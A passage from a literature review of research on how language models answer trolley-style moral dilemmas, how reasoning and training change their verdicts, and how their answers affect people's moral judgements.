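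The models' objection to personal harm extends beyond the footbridge case. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small and medium-sized models on 90 dilemmas, some newly written. All ten models pulled the lever in the switch case in over 90% of runs, and nine mostly refused to push the man off the footbridge. Hardly any would throw someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat or kill a patient for his organs. But the lifeboat and transplant cases are also well known, so these results are only weak evidence that the models aren't recalling familiar answers.

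A better test would use stories that no model has seen. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) describes a way to produce them. A language model fills in a causal template in which the harm is either a means or a side effect. Other versions vary whether the harm would have happened anyway and whether the agent causes it or lets it happen. If a model recalls famous verdicts, its answers should depend much less on these features in new stories than in trolley cases. The method doesn't vary personal force, so a study of the personal–impersonal gap would have to add it.

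### The reasons models give

The eight models in the 2025 study gave reasons for their choices, which the researchers summarised in a few words. The seven that would throw the switch mostly cited the number of lives or the total harm. The six that rejected the push gave these reasons:

| Model | Reason for not pushing |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Direct intentional killing |
| Llama 4 | Do not actively kill |
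| Perplexity's Sonar | Intentional killing |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Person used as an instrument |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Direct killing is impermissible |
| Grok 4 | Equivalent to murder |

Not all of these reasons distinguish the two cases. Throwing the switch also actively kills someone, so a model that consistently applied "do not actively kill" would not throw it. Claude's reason does distinguish them, because throwing the switch would work just as well if the side track were empty. Only Gemini would push the man, and its answer was that the numbers were the same in both cases.

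The models seem to object mainly to direct killing, rather than to breaking rules in general or deciding who dies. All eight judged that a man would be justified in stealing an overpriced drug to save his dying wife. When a lifeboat had room for only eight of nine people, every model chose someone to leave behind, including Mistral, which had declined to choose in both trolley cases. Yet the models tested by Singh and colleagues would hardly ever throw a person overboard. The two studies used different models and stories, so this comparison is tentative.

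Madur's five models also judged the loop case, in which nobody touches the victim but the victim's body stops the trolley. Their verdicts on this case provide a check on their reasons. The table shows each model's majority verdict from three answers, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum.

| | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | No | No |
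| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qwen3.5 | Yes | Yes | No |

All four models that rejected the push explained that it would use the stranger as a means. Claude and GPT-5.5 were consistent, because they rejected the loop too. But DeepSeek and Qwen approved of the loop, where the plan also depends on the victim's body. An objection to the act of pushing would fit their verdicts better, but neither gave that as its main reason. The prompt asked for the verdict before the reasoning, so the explanations may have been justifications for an answer the models had already given.

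Whether a model reasons before or after choosing can matter a good deal. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models 640 dilemmas based on those of the Moral Machine website, in which a self-driving car can spare only one of two groups. Each model either reasoned before choosing or chose first and then explained its choice. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 kinds, half outcome-based ("save the greatest number") and half rule-based ("treat everyone equally").

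| | Reasons first | Choice first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based share of reasons | 53% | 62% |
| Score for saving the larger group | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The shares are calculated from the published difference between outcome-based and rule-based reasons. The score is 1 if a model always saves the larger group and 0 if it always saves the smaller one.

Models that reasoned before choosing gave fewer outcome-based reasons but saved more people. Both can happen because "treat everyone equally" counts as a rule-based reason and is also a good reason to save five people instead of one. Models that chose first more often saved the smaller group. Samway and colleagues suspect that these choices came from associations in the training text, such as a higher regard for doctors than for criminals, and that the models then justified them by appealing to outcomes. The paper's abstract describes the reasoning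 before a choice as mostly rule-based, but on average it was close to evenly split.

Reasons given in advance were also more closely related to the choices than explanations given afterwards. This is some evidence that reasons affect verdicts, though a correlation can't establish it, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always determine its answer. Like the other studies of self-driving cars, this one doesn't test personal harm.

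### Before and after post-training

Singh and colleagues say safety training makes the models resist pushing the man. In some runs, they told the models to strictly follow a ranked list of moral rules, with minimising harm to humans at the top. Nine of the ten models still mostly refused to push him. If the models were simply weighing reasons, telling them which reason matters most should have had more effect.

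Other explanations also fit this result. A model could have learned a strong objection to pushing from human writing, and it might also fail to follow instructions. Some of the failures had nothing to do with avoiding violence. In one dilemma, a fire threatens four prototype robots. Command-R 7B, a small model from Cohere, had instructions to put human safety first, but its answer was to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save the robots, on the grounds that they could help rescue people in the future. This looks more like poor reasoning than a trained aversion to direct harm.

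Refusals, which the researchers counted as doing nothing, don't explain the result either. Nine of the ten models refused less than 2.6% of all prompts, and the tenth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, refused 19%.

Singh and colleagues didn't compare a model before and after post-training, which would be a more direct test. The available evidence comes from studies of other questions. Cheung and colleagues traced Llama's biases towards inaction and the word "no" to its chatbot training, but neither bias is the same as objecting to personal harm. *MoralReason* (2025) took a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not been through post-training and rewarded it for following a particular moral theory. The reward made the model more utilitarian or more deontological, depending on the theory, even on dilemmas unlike those used in training. Post-training can therefore produce either tendency, but this doesn't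 show what it did to commercial chatbots.

Samway and colleagues compared two stages of post-training in four open models. In the first, a model learns to imitate example replies. In the second, it learns from pairs of replies, one of which people or other models preferred. The second stage made the reasons of three models more rule-based and those of the fourth, the smallest, more outcome-based. In dilemmas where a car must hit one of two groups, it also made the models save the larger group more often. Training on preferred replies therefore doesn't seem to make models less concerned with how many people are saved. It could still make them object to pushing someone, which these dilemmas don't test because every option involves killing.

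The differences between developers also suggest that human writing alone may not produce the gap. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, yet Google's Gemini approved of the push in both the 2025 study and Madur's, while most of the others rejected it. But companies also choose different text for the first stage of training, so their models' disagreement doesn't show that post-training is responsible.

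### Turning reasoning on

Longer reasoning might change whether a model objects to pushing someone. Madur's study, from May 2026, tests this by varying the reasoning setting within the same model. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one is a poor test, because the two have usually had different training.

The 100 scenarios included 15 trolley problems, along with dilemmas about loyalty, theft, autonomous weapons and other subjects. Madur put each scenario to each model three times with reasoning off (or at minimal for Gemini, where it could not be turned off) and three times with a light reasoning setting. The majority answer in each set of three counted as the model's verdict. Models also chose a label for their approach from a list that included "utilitarian" and "deontological".

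| | Average reasoning, in tokens | Verdicts changed | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Few verdicts changed, and some of those changes were probably chance, since even at a fixed setting a model's three answers disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. Claude's result is a weak test of deliberation because Claude wrote only about a sentence of reasoning per question. Gemini wrote several hundred words, which makes its result more informative, and it changed its verdict just as rarely.

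Madur doesn't report whether the changed verdicts tended towards approving or rejecting harm. The labels models gave their answers didn't shift in a common direction. DeepSeek called itself utilitarian in 43% of its answers with reasoning off and 48% with it on, while GPT-5.5 used both "utilitarian" and "deontological" slightly more often with reasoning on. None of these changes was statistically significant. In every model, reasoning changed the label more often than the verdict.

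Overall agreement between the models was nearly the same with reasoning off (0.78) and on (0.79), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With reasoning off, all five models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios, but on the other 21, which included the loop and footbridge cases, agreement was 0.08, barely better than chance.

Reasoning seemed to make the models agree more on the disputed scenarios. The average number of agreeing pairs, out of the ten possible among five models, rose from 5.4 to 6.7. A second measure of agreement rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but the 95% confidence interval for the increase includes zero (−0.05 to 0.36). Reasoning created a disagreement in four of the 79 easier scenarios, three of them trolley problems.

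These changes may partly result from Madur sorting the scenarios by whether the models agreed when reasoning was off. Some of the disagreements would have been flukes, and these would tend to disappear in a second set of answers even if reasoning had no effect. Some of the agreements would also have been flukes, so new disagreements would appear among the easier scenarios. Asking the models again with reasoning off would show how much of the change was due to the sorting.

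Studies that compare different models find larger effects. Samway and colleagues paired six reasoning models with similar ordinary models and told the ordinary models to reason before choosing. The reasoning model saved the larger group more often in all six pairs and gave more outcome-based reasons in five. Himmelreich found that both reasoning models were more willing than GPT-4o to approve of the push in the footbridge case. Training a model to reason may change its moral judgements even if turning reasoning on and off changes few of them.

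### Following a rule or preventing harm

More reasoning might make a model care more about outcomes or more about rules. Most dilemmas about everyday misconduct can't show which, because following the rule is also the less harmful choice. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, October 2026) tested three small open models on 264 scenarios in which following the rule caused harm.

In each scenario, someone absent is about to suffer a loss, and a written rule requires approval for the action that would prevent it. The model can follow the rule and let the loss happen, break the rule openly to prevent it, or contact the person who gives approval, which will take too long. The model does not benefit personally from breaking the rule.

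GPT-OSS-20B showed the largest change. Without reasoning, it broke the rule to protect the person in 140 of the 258 scenarios with usable answers. After reasoning, it did so in 65. It switched directly between breaking and following the rule in 44 scenarios, and in 42 of those it switched to following it. Many of the other changes were from breaking the rule to contacting the approver.

The other two models either reasoned about what was at stake or, for comparison, restated the situation in the same number of tokens. Reasoning made OLMo-3 less likely to break the rule (by 7.6 percentage points) and more likely to follow it and let the loss happen (by 12.3 points). It also made Llama 3.1 8B less likely to break the rule (by 5 points), but this model mostly shifted to contacting the approver and became slightly less likely to follow the rule.

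Reasoning made all three models less willing to break a rule to protect someone, and moved two of them towards letting the harm happen. This is strong evidence against the idea that reasoning always makes models favour the better outcome. It is weaker evidence about the footbridge dilemma, because these rules were office procedures and breaking them didn't require hurting anyone. Larger models may also behave differently.

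The result seems to conflict with Samway and colleagues' finding that models save more people when they reason first. This may be because reasoning leads models to give more weight to whatever the prompt spells out. The self-driving car dilemmas state how many people are in each group, while the approval dilemmas state a rule. Sauter and Schirmer found that most models' judgements shifted most when the text listed the benefits, which fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly. A study could do so by adding a rule to the car dilemmas and checking whether reasoning still leads models to save more people.

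### Discussing the dilemma in a group

Models can also deliberate with one another. Keshmirian and colleagues had copies of the same model discuss dilemmas in twos and threes. Over six rounds, the copies explained their views, responded to each other and tried to agree. Each copy then privately rated how acceptable the sacrifice was, from 1 to 7. The researchers compared these ratings with those of models that had judged the dilemmas alone.

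Discussion made the six models approve more of sacrifices involving personal harm (β = 0.594, standard error 0.051) but had no significant effect on their approval of impersonal ones. β is a change in log-odds, so the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale rose by a factor of about 1.8. For example, if 30% of a model's solo ratings were above the midpoint, about 44% would be above it after discussion. The increase appeared in all six models, although in GPT-4.1 it was significant only in groups of three.

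The models approved of personal harm more after discussion, which suggests that their objection to it isn't a fixed prohibition. Post-training could still have produced the objection, since the effects of training may weaken over a long conversation. The groups also wrote much more text than the models working alone. Having a single model write for six rounds would show whether discussion matters or only length. Solitary reasoning doesn't seem to have the same effect, since two of the six were reasoning models and discussion still raised their approval.

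Human groups also approve of more sacrifices than individuals do. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a 2025 study that used the CNI model to find out why. It found that groups were more sensitive to consequences, but no less sensitive to moral norms and no less inclined towards inaction. An earlier proposal, that being in a group reduces stress and negative emotion, would be hard to apply to language models.

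Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that the mechanism in models differs from the one in people and varies across models. When they separated the CNI dilemmas by type, GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a norm when doing so produced a better outcome. Llama 3.3 groups did too, but they also became more favourable to choices with the worst outcomes, which greater concern for consequences can't explain.

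The evidence for these mechanisms is less clear than the evidence that approval increased. On average across the six models, discussion had a significant effect only in dilemmas where acting both followed the norm and produced the better outcome. The researchers interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences, as in people. But greater respect for norms or less reluctance to act would have the same effect in those dilemmas, so we can't tell from this result which changed.

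The results on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale are also hard to interpret because the paper's text and its table of individual models seem to conflict. According to the text, discussion increased impartial beneficence. But if the table's figures are group scores minus solo scores, as the heading implies, discussion lowered impartial beneficence in most models and increased acceptance of instrumental harm in five of the six. The two results would suggest quite different mechanisms for the effect of discussion.

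### The dual-process comparison

One could compare a model's quick answer to the emotional reaction in Greene's dual-process account, and its longer reasoning to deliberation. If the analogy holds, a model should reject the push when it answers immediately and become more willing to approve of it as it reasons.

The first half fits most models reasonably well, since they usually reject the push without extended reasoning. The second half has mixed support. In Himmelreich's study, reasoning models approved of the push more often than GPT-4o did, and group discussion also raised approval of personal sacrifices. But turning reasoning on changed few verdicts in Madur's study, and in Reblitz-Richardson's it made models less willing to break a rule to prevent harm.

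The mechanisms also differ. When a developer turns on a model's reasoning, the same network writes more text before it answers. There is no reason to think its immediate answer comes from anything like emotion. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* suggests that models, which have no bodily aversion to pushing, learned how people describe the moral importance of physical force, and that safety training may have reinforced this.

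That suggestion combines two of the four explanations, and current evidence can't separate them. Commercial chatbots have been through both stages of training, so a gap in their answers could come from either. It is also hard to tell recall from reasoning on famous cases, because a model's statement that the push uses a person as a means could come from applying a principle or from repeating the standard explanation.

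Researchers could make progress on both problems by giving new, matched dilemmas to the same open model before post-training and after each stage of it. Models often don't answer questions properly before post-training, so researchers would need to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. A gap present before post-training would suggest that it came from human writing, while one that appeared only later would suggest that post-training produced it. If the gap existed for the footbridge but not for the new dilemmas, recall would be the best explanation. To test the reasons explanation, researchers could vary personal force and the use of the victim as a means separately, and check whether each model's verdicts follow the reason it gives.

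## Whether people accept the judgements that models give

A model's verdict can match the majority's even though few people would accept its answer after reading it, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose 70 out of 100 people would reject pushing the stranger off the footbridge. If a model also rejects the push, but only because the stranger is well dressed, few readers would accept its answer. Another model might argue for the push so well that 60 of the 100 agree, including 30 who would otherwise have rejected it.

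Garcia and colleagues tested acceptance by showing the answers they had collected to 230 new participants, nine in ten of them in the UK. Two sets of answers paired people's answers with those of one model, and a third contained rewritten answers. Each rater read 45 or 46 answers, about half of them from a model, and only one rater read each answer. Raters guessed whether a person or an AI had written each answer, and said whether they agreed with its yes-or-no verdict and with its justification. They earned a small bonus for correct guesses about the author.

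### Real authors and supposed authors

Raters correctly identified whether a person or a model had written an answer 64% of the time in the set with text-davinci-002 and 71% in the set with the newer text-davinci-003. Guessing would have given about 50%. Raters tended to attribute an answer to a person if it was short, had typos or used the first person.

The researchers scored agreement as 1 if a rater accepted both the verdict and the justification, 0.5 if they accepted only one, and 0 if they accepted neither. In the non-moral scenarios, such as when to buy a computer, raters agreed more with people's answers. In the personal dilemmas, they agreed more with the models' answers, although this preference was significant only for text-davinci-003. In the impersonal dilemmas, there was no significant difference.

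The results changed when the researchers sorted the answers by who the rater *thought* had written them. In all three kinds of scenario, raters agreed less with answers they attributed to an AI. People could prefer the models' answers to personal dilemmas and also prefer the answers they thought were human if they often guessed the author wrong. In this invented example, raters identify 70% of authors correctly, and each cell shows how many answers they agreed with.

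| | Thought a person wrote it | Thought a model wrote it | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 42 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 54 of 100 |
| A model wrote it | 24 of 30 | 42 of 70 | 66 of 100 |
| All | 66 of 100 | 54 of 100 | |

Raters agree with 66% of the model's answers and 54% of people's. They also agree more often with answers they think a person wrote (66%) than with answers they attribute to a model (54%). They agree most often with the model's answers that they mistake for a person's.

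People may have preferred the model's answers in personal dilemmas because they more often shared its verdict, so the preference doesn't show that it argued better. If 30% of people approve of a sacrifice, and readers agree with any answer that gives their own verdict, two people picked at random will agree 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). A model that always says no will match a reader's verdict 70% of the time, because it never gives the minority's answer. Text-davinci-003 may have had a similar advantage, since it approved of fewer personal sacrifices than people did and its answers varied little. Comparing a person's "no" with a model's "no" to the same dilemma would remove this advantage, but the paper reports no such comparison.

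Raters agreed less with answers they thought an AI had written, which Garcia and colleagues interpret as a bias against AI. But the raters may have disliked an answer first and then concluded that a machine wrote it. To separate these explanations, researchers can give all raters the same text and randomly tell each one that it came from an AI or a person.

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, gave 1,008 people in the UK advice on sacrificial dilemmas. People trusted the same advice less when it was labelled as coming from an AI, and said they would blame someone more for following it. But Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that the label made no significant difference to how good 189 people thought the advice was, or to their own judgements after reading it. The only difference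 was that they rated the supposed human as more trustworthy and reliable. Believing that an AI is speaking seems to lower trust in the speaker, but there is less evidence that it makes people disagree with what they read. At least part of the bias among Garcia and colleagues' raters may therefore have come from guessing that answers they disliked came from an AI.

### Typos and cost-benefit words

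To find out how much raters relied on surface features, Garcia and colleagues had text-davinci-003 rewrite text-davinci-002's justifications. They told it to keep the meaning but use simple language, stay under 120 characters and make an occasional spelling mistake, and they gave it three human justifications to imitate. The model made too many mistakes, so they corrected about a fifth of them. The rewritten justifications then matched people's in length and number of typos.

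With these answers, raters identified the author more often than chance, but less than 60% of the time. They no longer preferred the model's answers in personal dilemmas, but they still agreed less with answers they attributed to an AI. They also kept taking typos as a sign of a human author, although typos were now equally common in human and model answers.

The researchers think the lost preference probably means that the quality of the language affects how acceptable a judgement seems. This is hard to establish from their data, because the preference for text-davinci-002 was not significant before the rewriting either, so there was little preference to lose. Cutting an argument to 120 characters also removes reasons, not just polish. In the original two sets, length, typos and use of the first person did not predict whether raters agreed.

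Garcia and colleagues trained a classifier to predict agreement from the words in each justification, then estimated how much each word contributed to the prediction. Words about costs and benefits, such as "lives", "save" and "deaths", predicted disagreement, while "murder" predicted agreement. In the rewritten set, words such as "save" and "sacrificing" also led raters to suspect that an AI had written the answer. The researchers suggest that people expect machines to reason about costs and benefits, even though these models were no more utilitarian than people.

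A simpler explanation is that "lives" and "save" often appear in answers that approve of a personal sacrifice, which most people reject. Raters may have objected to the verdict rather than the words. They may also dislike utilitarian reasoning from anyone. Myers and Everett found that people trusted utilitarian advisers less, whether human or AI, when the plan used the victim's death as a means, even after accounting for whether people agreed with the advice. Researchers could test whether the words themselves matter by writing two justifications for the same verdict on the same dilemma, only one of which mentions the number of lives.

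### Students, an ethicist and the question of style

People also seem to prefer a model's moral explanations when they don't know that a model is involved. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed ten pairs of short passages to a representative sample of US adults. In each pair, a student wrote one passage and GPT-4 wrote the other, both explaining why an action was or wasn't wrong. Five of the actions were harmful, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and the other five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Of the 299 people who completed the survey, 286 passed the attention checks.

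The students' passages were the best of those from 68 undergraduates, while the researchers used GPT-4's first reply each time. Participants rated GPT-4 as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous than the students, and as the better person. On average, they sided with GPT-4 in about two more of the ten pairs than they did with the student. Their ratings of compassion, emotion and bias did not differ significantly.

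Only seven people guessed that a machine had written some of the passages. When the researchers then told participants that a machine had written one passage in each pair, 80% identified that passage in more than half of the pairs. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4's answers by their quality.

None of these cases was a sacrificial dilemma. In the pair that the paper prints as an example, both passages condemn an armed robbery, which most people already think is wrong, so readers could only prefer one explanation to the other. The study is therefore better evidence of how people judge GPT-4's justifications than of whether they accept its verdicts, and it doesn't show whether they would accept its view of the footbridge dilemma.

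Undergraduates may also be easy to outperform. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compares a model with a professional ethicist, which is a harder standard. According to Landes and colleagues, people rated the model's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than the ethicist's.

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues in the same journal, attributes GPT-4's advantage to its style. This is plausible, since fluent, formal prose can make an ordinary thought sound wise, and GPT-4's passages were also longer, averaging 405 characters to the students' 324. When Aharoni and colleagues asked participants how the two sources differed, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. But participants gave those answers after the reveal, and the question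 was about telling the sources apart, so the answers don't show why people had preferred GPT-4. The preference was also about twice as strong for harmful actions as for breaches of convention, which style alone wouldn't obviously explain unless GPT-4 also wrote better about harm.

One way to test the objection is to make the model write like the person it is compared with. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a pilot study that did this with twenty dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* column. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of his writing, and asked participants whose advice was more useful. However, one example may not remove every difference in style.

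A fuller test would vary reasons and style separately:

| | Student's style | Model's style |
|---|---|---|
| **Student's reasons** | Original student answer | Student answer, rewritten |
| **Model's reasons** | Model answer, rewritten | Original model answer |

If style explains the preference, readers will favour both answers in the right-hand column; if the reasons explain it, they will favour both in the bottom row. Independent judges would first have to check that each rewritten answer kept the same verdict and reasons. Garcia and colleagues' rewritten answers roughly fill the bottom-left cell, but nobody checked how many of the reasons remained after the answers were cut to 120 characters. The top-right cell is more informative, because a student's argument that became as popular as GPT-4's after a change of wording would be strong evidence for the objection.

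### How model answers change people's judgements

An answer's effect on people's views is separate from how much they admire it. To test whether advice changes people's views, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) showed them advice from ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one person to save others, labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a human adviser. As Myers and Everett summarise the results, people's approval of the sacrifice in the footbridge dilemma depended on which advice they had read, whatever the label. Pfeffer and colleagues add that people may not notice this influence. A chatbot that gives inconsistent advice could therefore push two users in opposite directions on the same question.

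Longer conversations can have effects that last for weeks. Lyu and colleagues' deontological chatbot had raised people's D (the tendency to reject harm), and their utilitarian one had raised people's U (the tendency to favour the better outcome). When they tested the same people again two weeks later, both scores were still well above where they had started. D had fallen somewhat since the conversations, while U had not changed significantly. Over the two weeks, the difference between the two groups fell from 0.90 to 0.53 standard deviations on D and from 0.98 to 0.73 on U.

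Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may instead have remembered their earlier conclusions.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the effect extended to other questions. A control group judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. After the dilemmas, participants rated 11 proposed policies, including compulsory organ donation, mandatory vaccination, gun restrictions and the death penalty. The deontological version raised D, and people with a higher D were less willing to vote for any of the policies. The utilitarian version raised U, but this had no significant effect on support for any policy. The researchers had expected this, because people who care about outcomes can still disagree about what a policy's outcomes will be.

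These policy effects are indirect. They are estimates of how much support changed *through* D, based on a statistical model in which D affects people's views on policy. The conversations were randomly assigned, but they only partly determined people's D scores, so something else associated with a high D could account for part of the link between D and policy views. The evidence that the chatbots changed people's answers to the dilemmas is considerably stronger than the evidence that they changed people's views on policy.

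Tamura and colleagues tested the effect of a single argument instead of a long conversation. Their 130 Japanese participants judged the switch and footbridge cases, then saw a recording of ChatGPT writing an argument against their judgements. They read the argument aloud and judged again. In the switch case 32% moved to the other side of the scale, and in the footbridge case 37% did.

| Reversed their judgement | Aged 19 to 28 | Aged 65 to 83 |
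|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% |

The age difference in reversals was not quite significant (p = 0.08), although older people's ratings moved significantly further in the switch case. Among older people, those who reversed their judgement of the push had lower scores on most of the cognitive tests. In both cases, people who had found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse their judgement. Neither general trust in AI nor experience with chatbots predicted reversals.

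Tamura and colleagues expected more reversals in the switch case, because they thought an emotional objection to pushing would be hard to change by argument. But people were no harder to argue into or out of pushing. The researchers acknowledge that the same arguments might have worked equally well coming from a person. The study also had no group that answered twice without reading an argument, so some of the reversals may have been ordinary wavering. Participants may also have felt some pressure to give way, because they read the argument aloud to an experimenter who had just reminded them of their answer.

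Landes and colleagues tested whether people change their minds because a model gives them good reasons. They gave 663 people two everyday dilemmas. In one, you have promised to sell your laptop to your uncle for $200 and then find that you could get $300 online. A chatbot recommended the selfish option to everyone. Some people read sensible reasons for it, some read absurd reasons, such as that the laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated, and some read only the recommendation and a restatement of the situation.

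The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale. Sensible reasons did not move them significantly further, though people rated that advice more highly. Absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and then defer to it. They also mention a 2026 experiment by Krügel and colleagues in which adding a justification to advice about a sacrificial dilemma did not change its influence.

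If this is right, better prose or better reasons may make people think more highly of an answer, but a plain recommendation changes their judgement just as much. Recommendations may have less effect where people hold firm views, though, since few would feel as strongly about the laptop as about killing someone.

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. They trusted AI advisers less than human ones, but their judgements still tended to move towards the AI's advice, especially when that advice was deontological.

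### Human answers as a standard

If models influence people's judgements, the two can come to agree without any change in the model. Comparisons between models and people usually don't account for this, because they treat people's answers as fixed.

The table below uses the results from Japan to estimate roughly how large the effect could be. It starts from the participants' approval rates before they read anything. It assumes that people who see an opposing view reverse their judgement at the rates Tamura and colleagues found, whichever side they start on, and that nobody else changes their mind.

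| | Switch | Footbridge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading anything | 65% | 27% | 38 points |
| After ChatGPT argues against everyone | 55% | 44% | 11 points |
| After a model approves of the switch and rejects the push | 76% | 17% | 59 points |

The last row is closest to ordinary use, since most chatbots approve of the switch and reject the push. In that row, people's sensitivity to personal harm grows by more than half. The average difference between their approval rates and those of a model that always gives these two verdicts falls from 31 points to 20. A researcher who tested people only afterwards would find that the model resembled them fairly well and might conclude that the model had learned their values. These figures are at the upper end because everyone in the experiment had to read an argument about the case they were judging.

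People have always influenced one another's moral views, so human answers were never strictly independent. But friends, priests and newspapers disagree, so much of their influence cancels out across a large sample. Millions of people, by contrast, may consult the same chatbot. Pfeffer and colleagues cite a figure of about a billion messages a day to ChatGPT, and warn that any moral leaning it has could affect society as a whole. Inconsistent advice would weaken this effect, since users who word their questions differently may get opposite answers.

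Garcia and colleagues' raters didn't give their own verdict on a dilemma before reading someone else's, so their acceptance of a model's verdict doesn't show whether they already agreed with it or were persuaded by it. Asking for their own verdict first would distinguish the two, although people who have committed themselves to an answer may be harder to persuade.

Researchers can also use human answers from before chatbots became common, such as the Moral Machine data. But approval of the push seems to have risen from one generation to the next, so an old sample may differ from people today for reasons unrelated to AI. New studies could record how much each participant uses chatbots and compare heavy users with people who have never tried one, though the two groups will usually differ in other ways. In the Japanese sample, 84% of the younger adults and only 12% of the older ones had used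 a language model, yet their initial approval rates did not differ significantly in either case. This is only slight evidence that chatbots had not yet changed people's answers much, because the small sample or other differences between the generations could hide a real effect.
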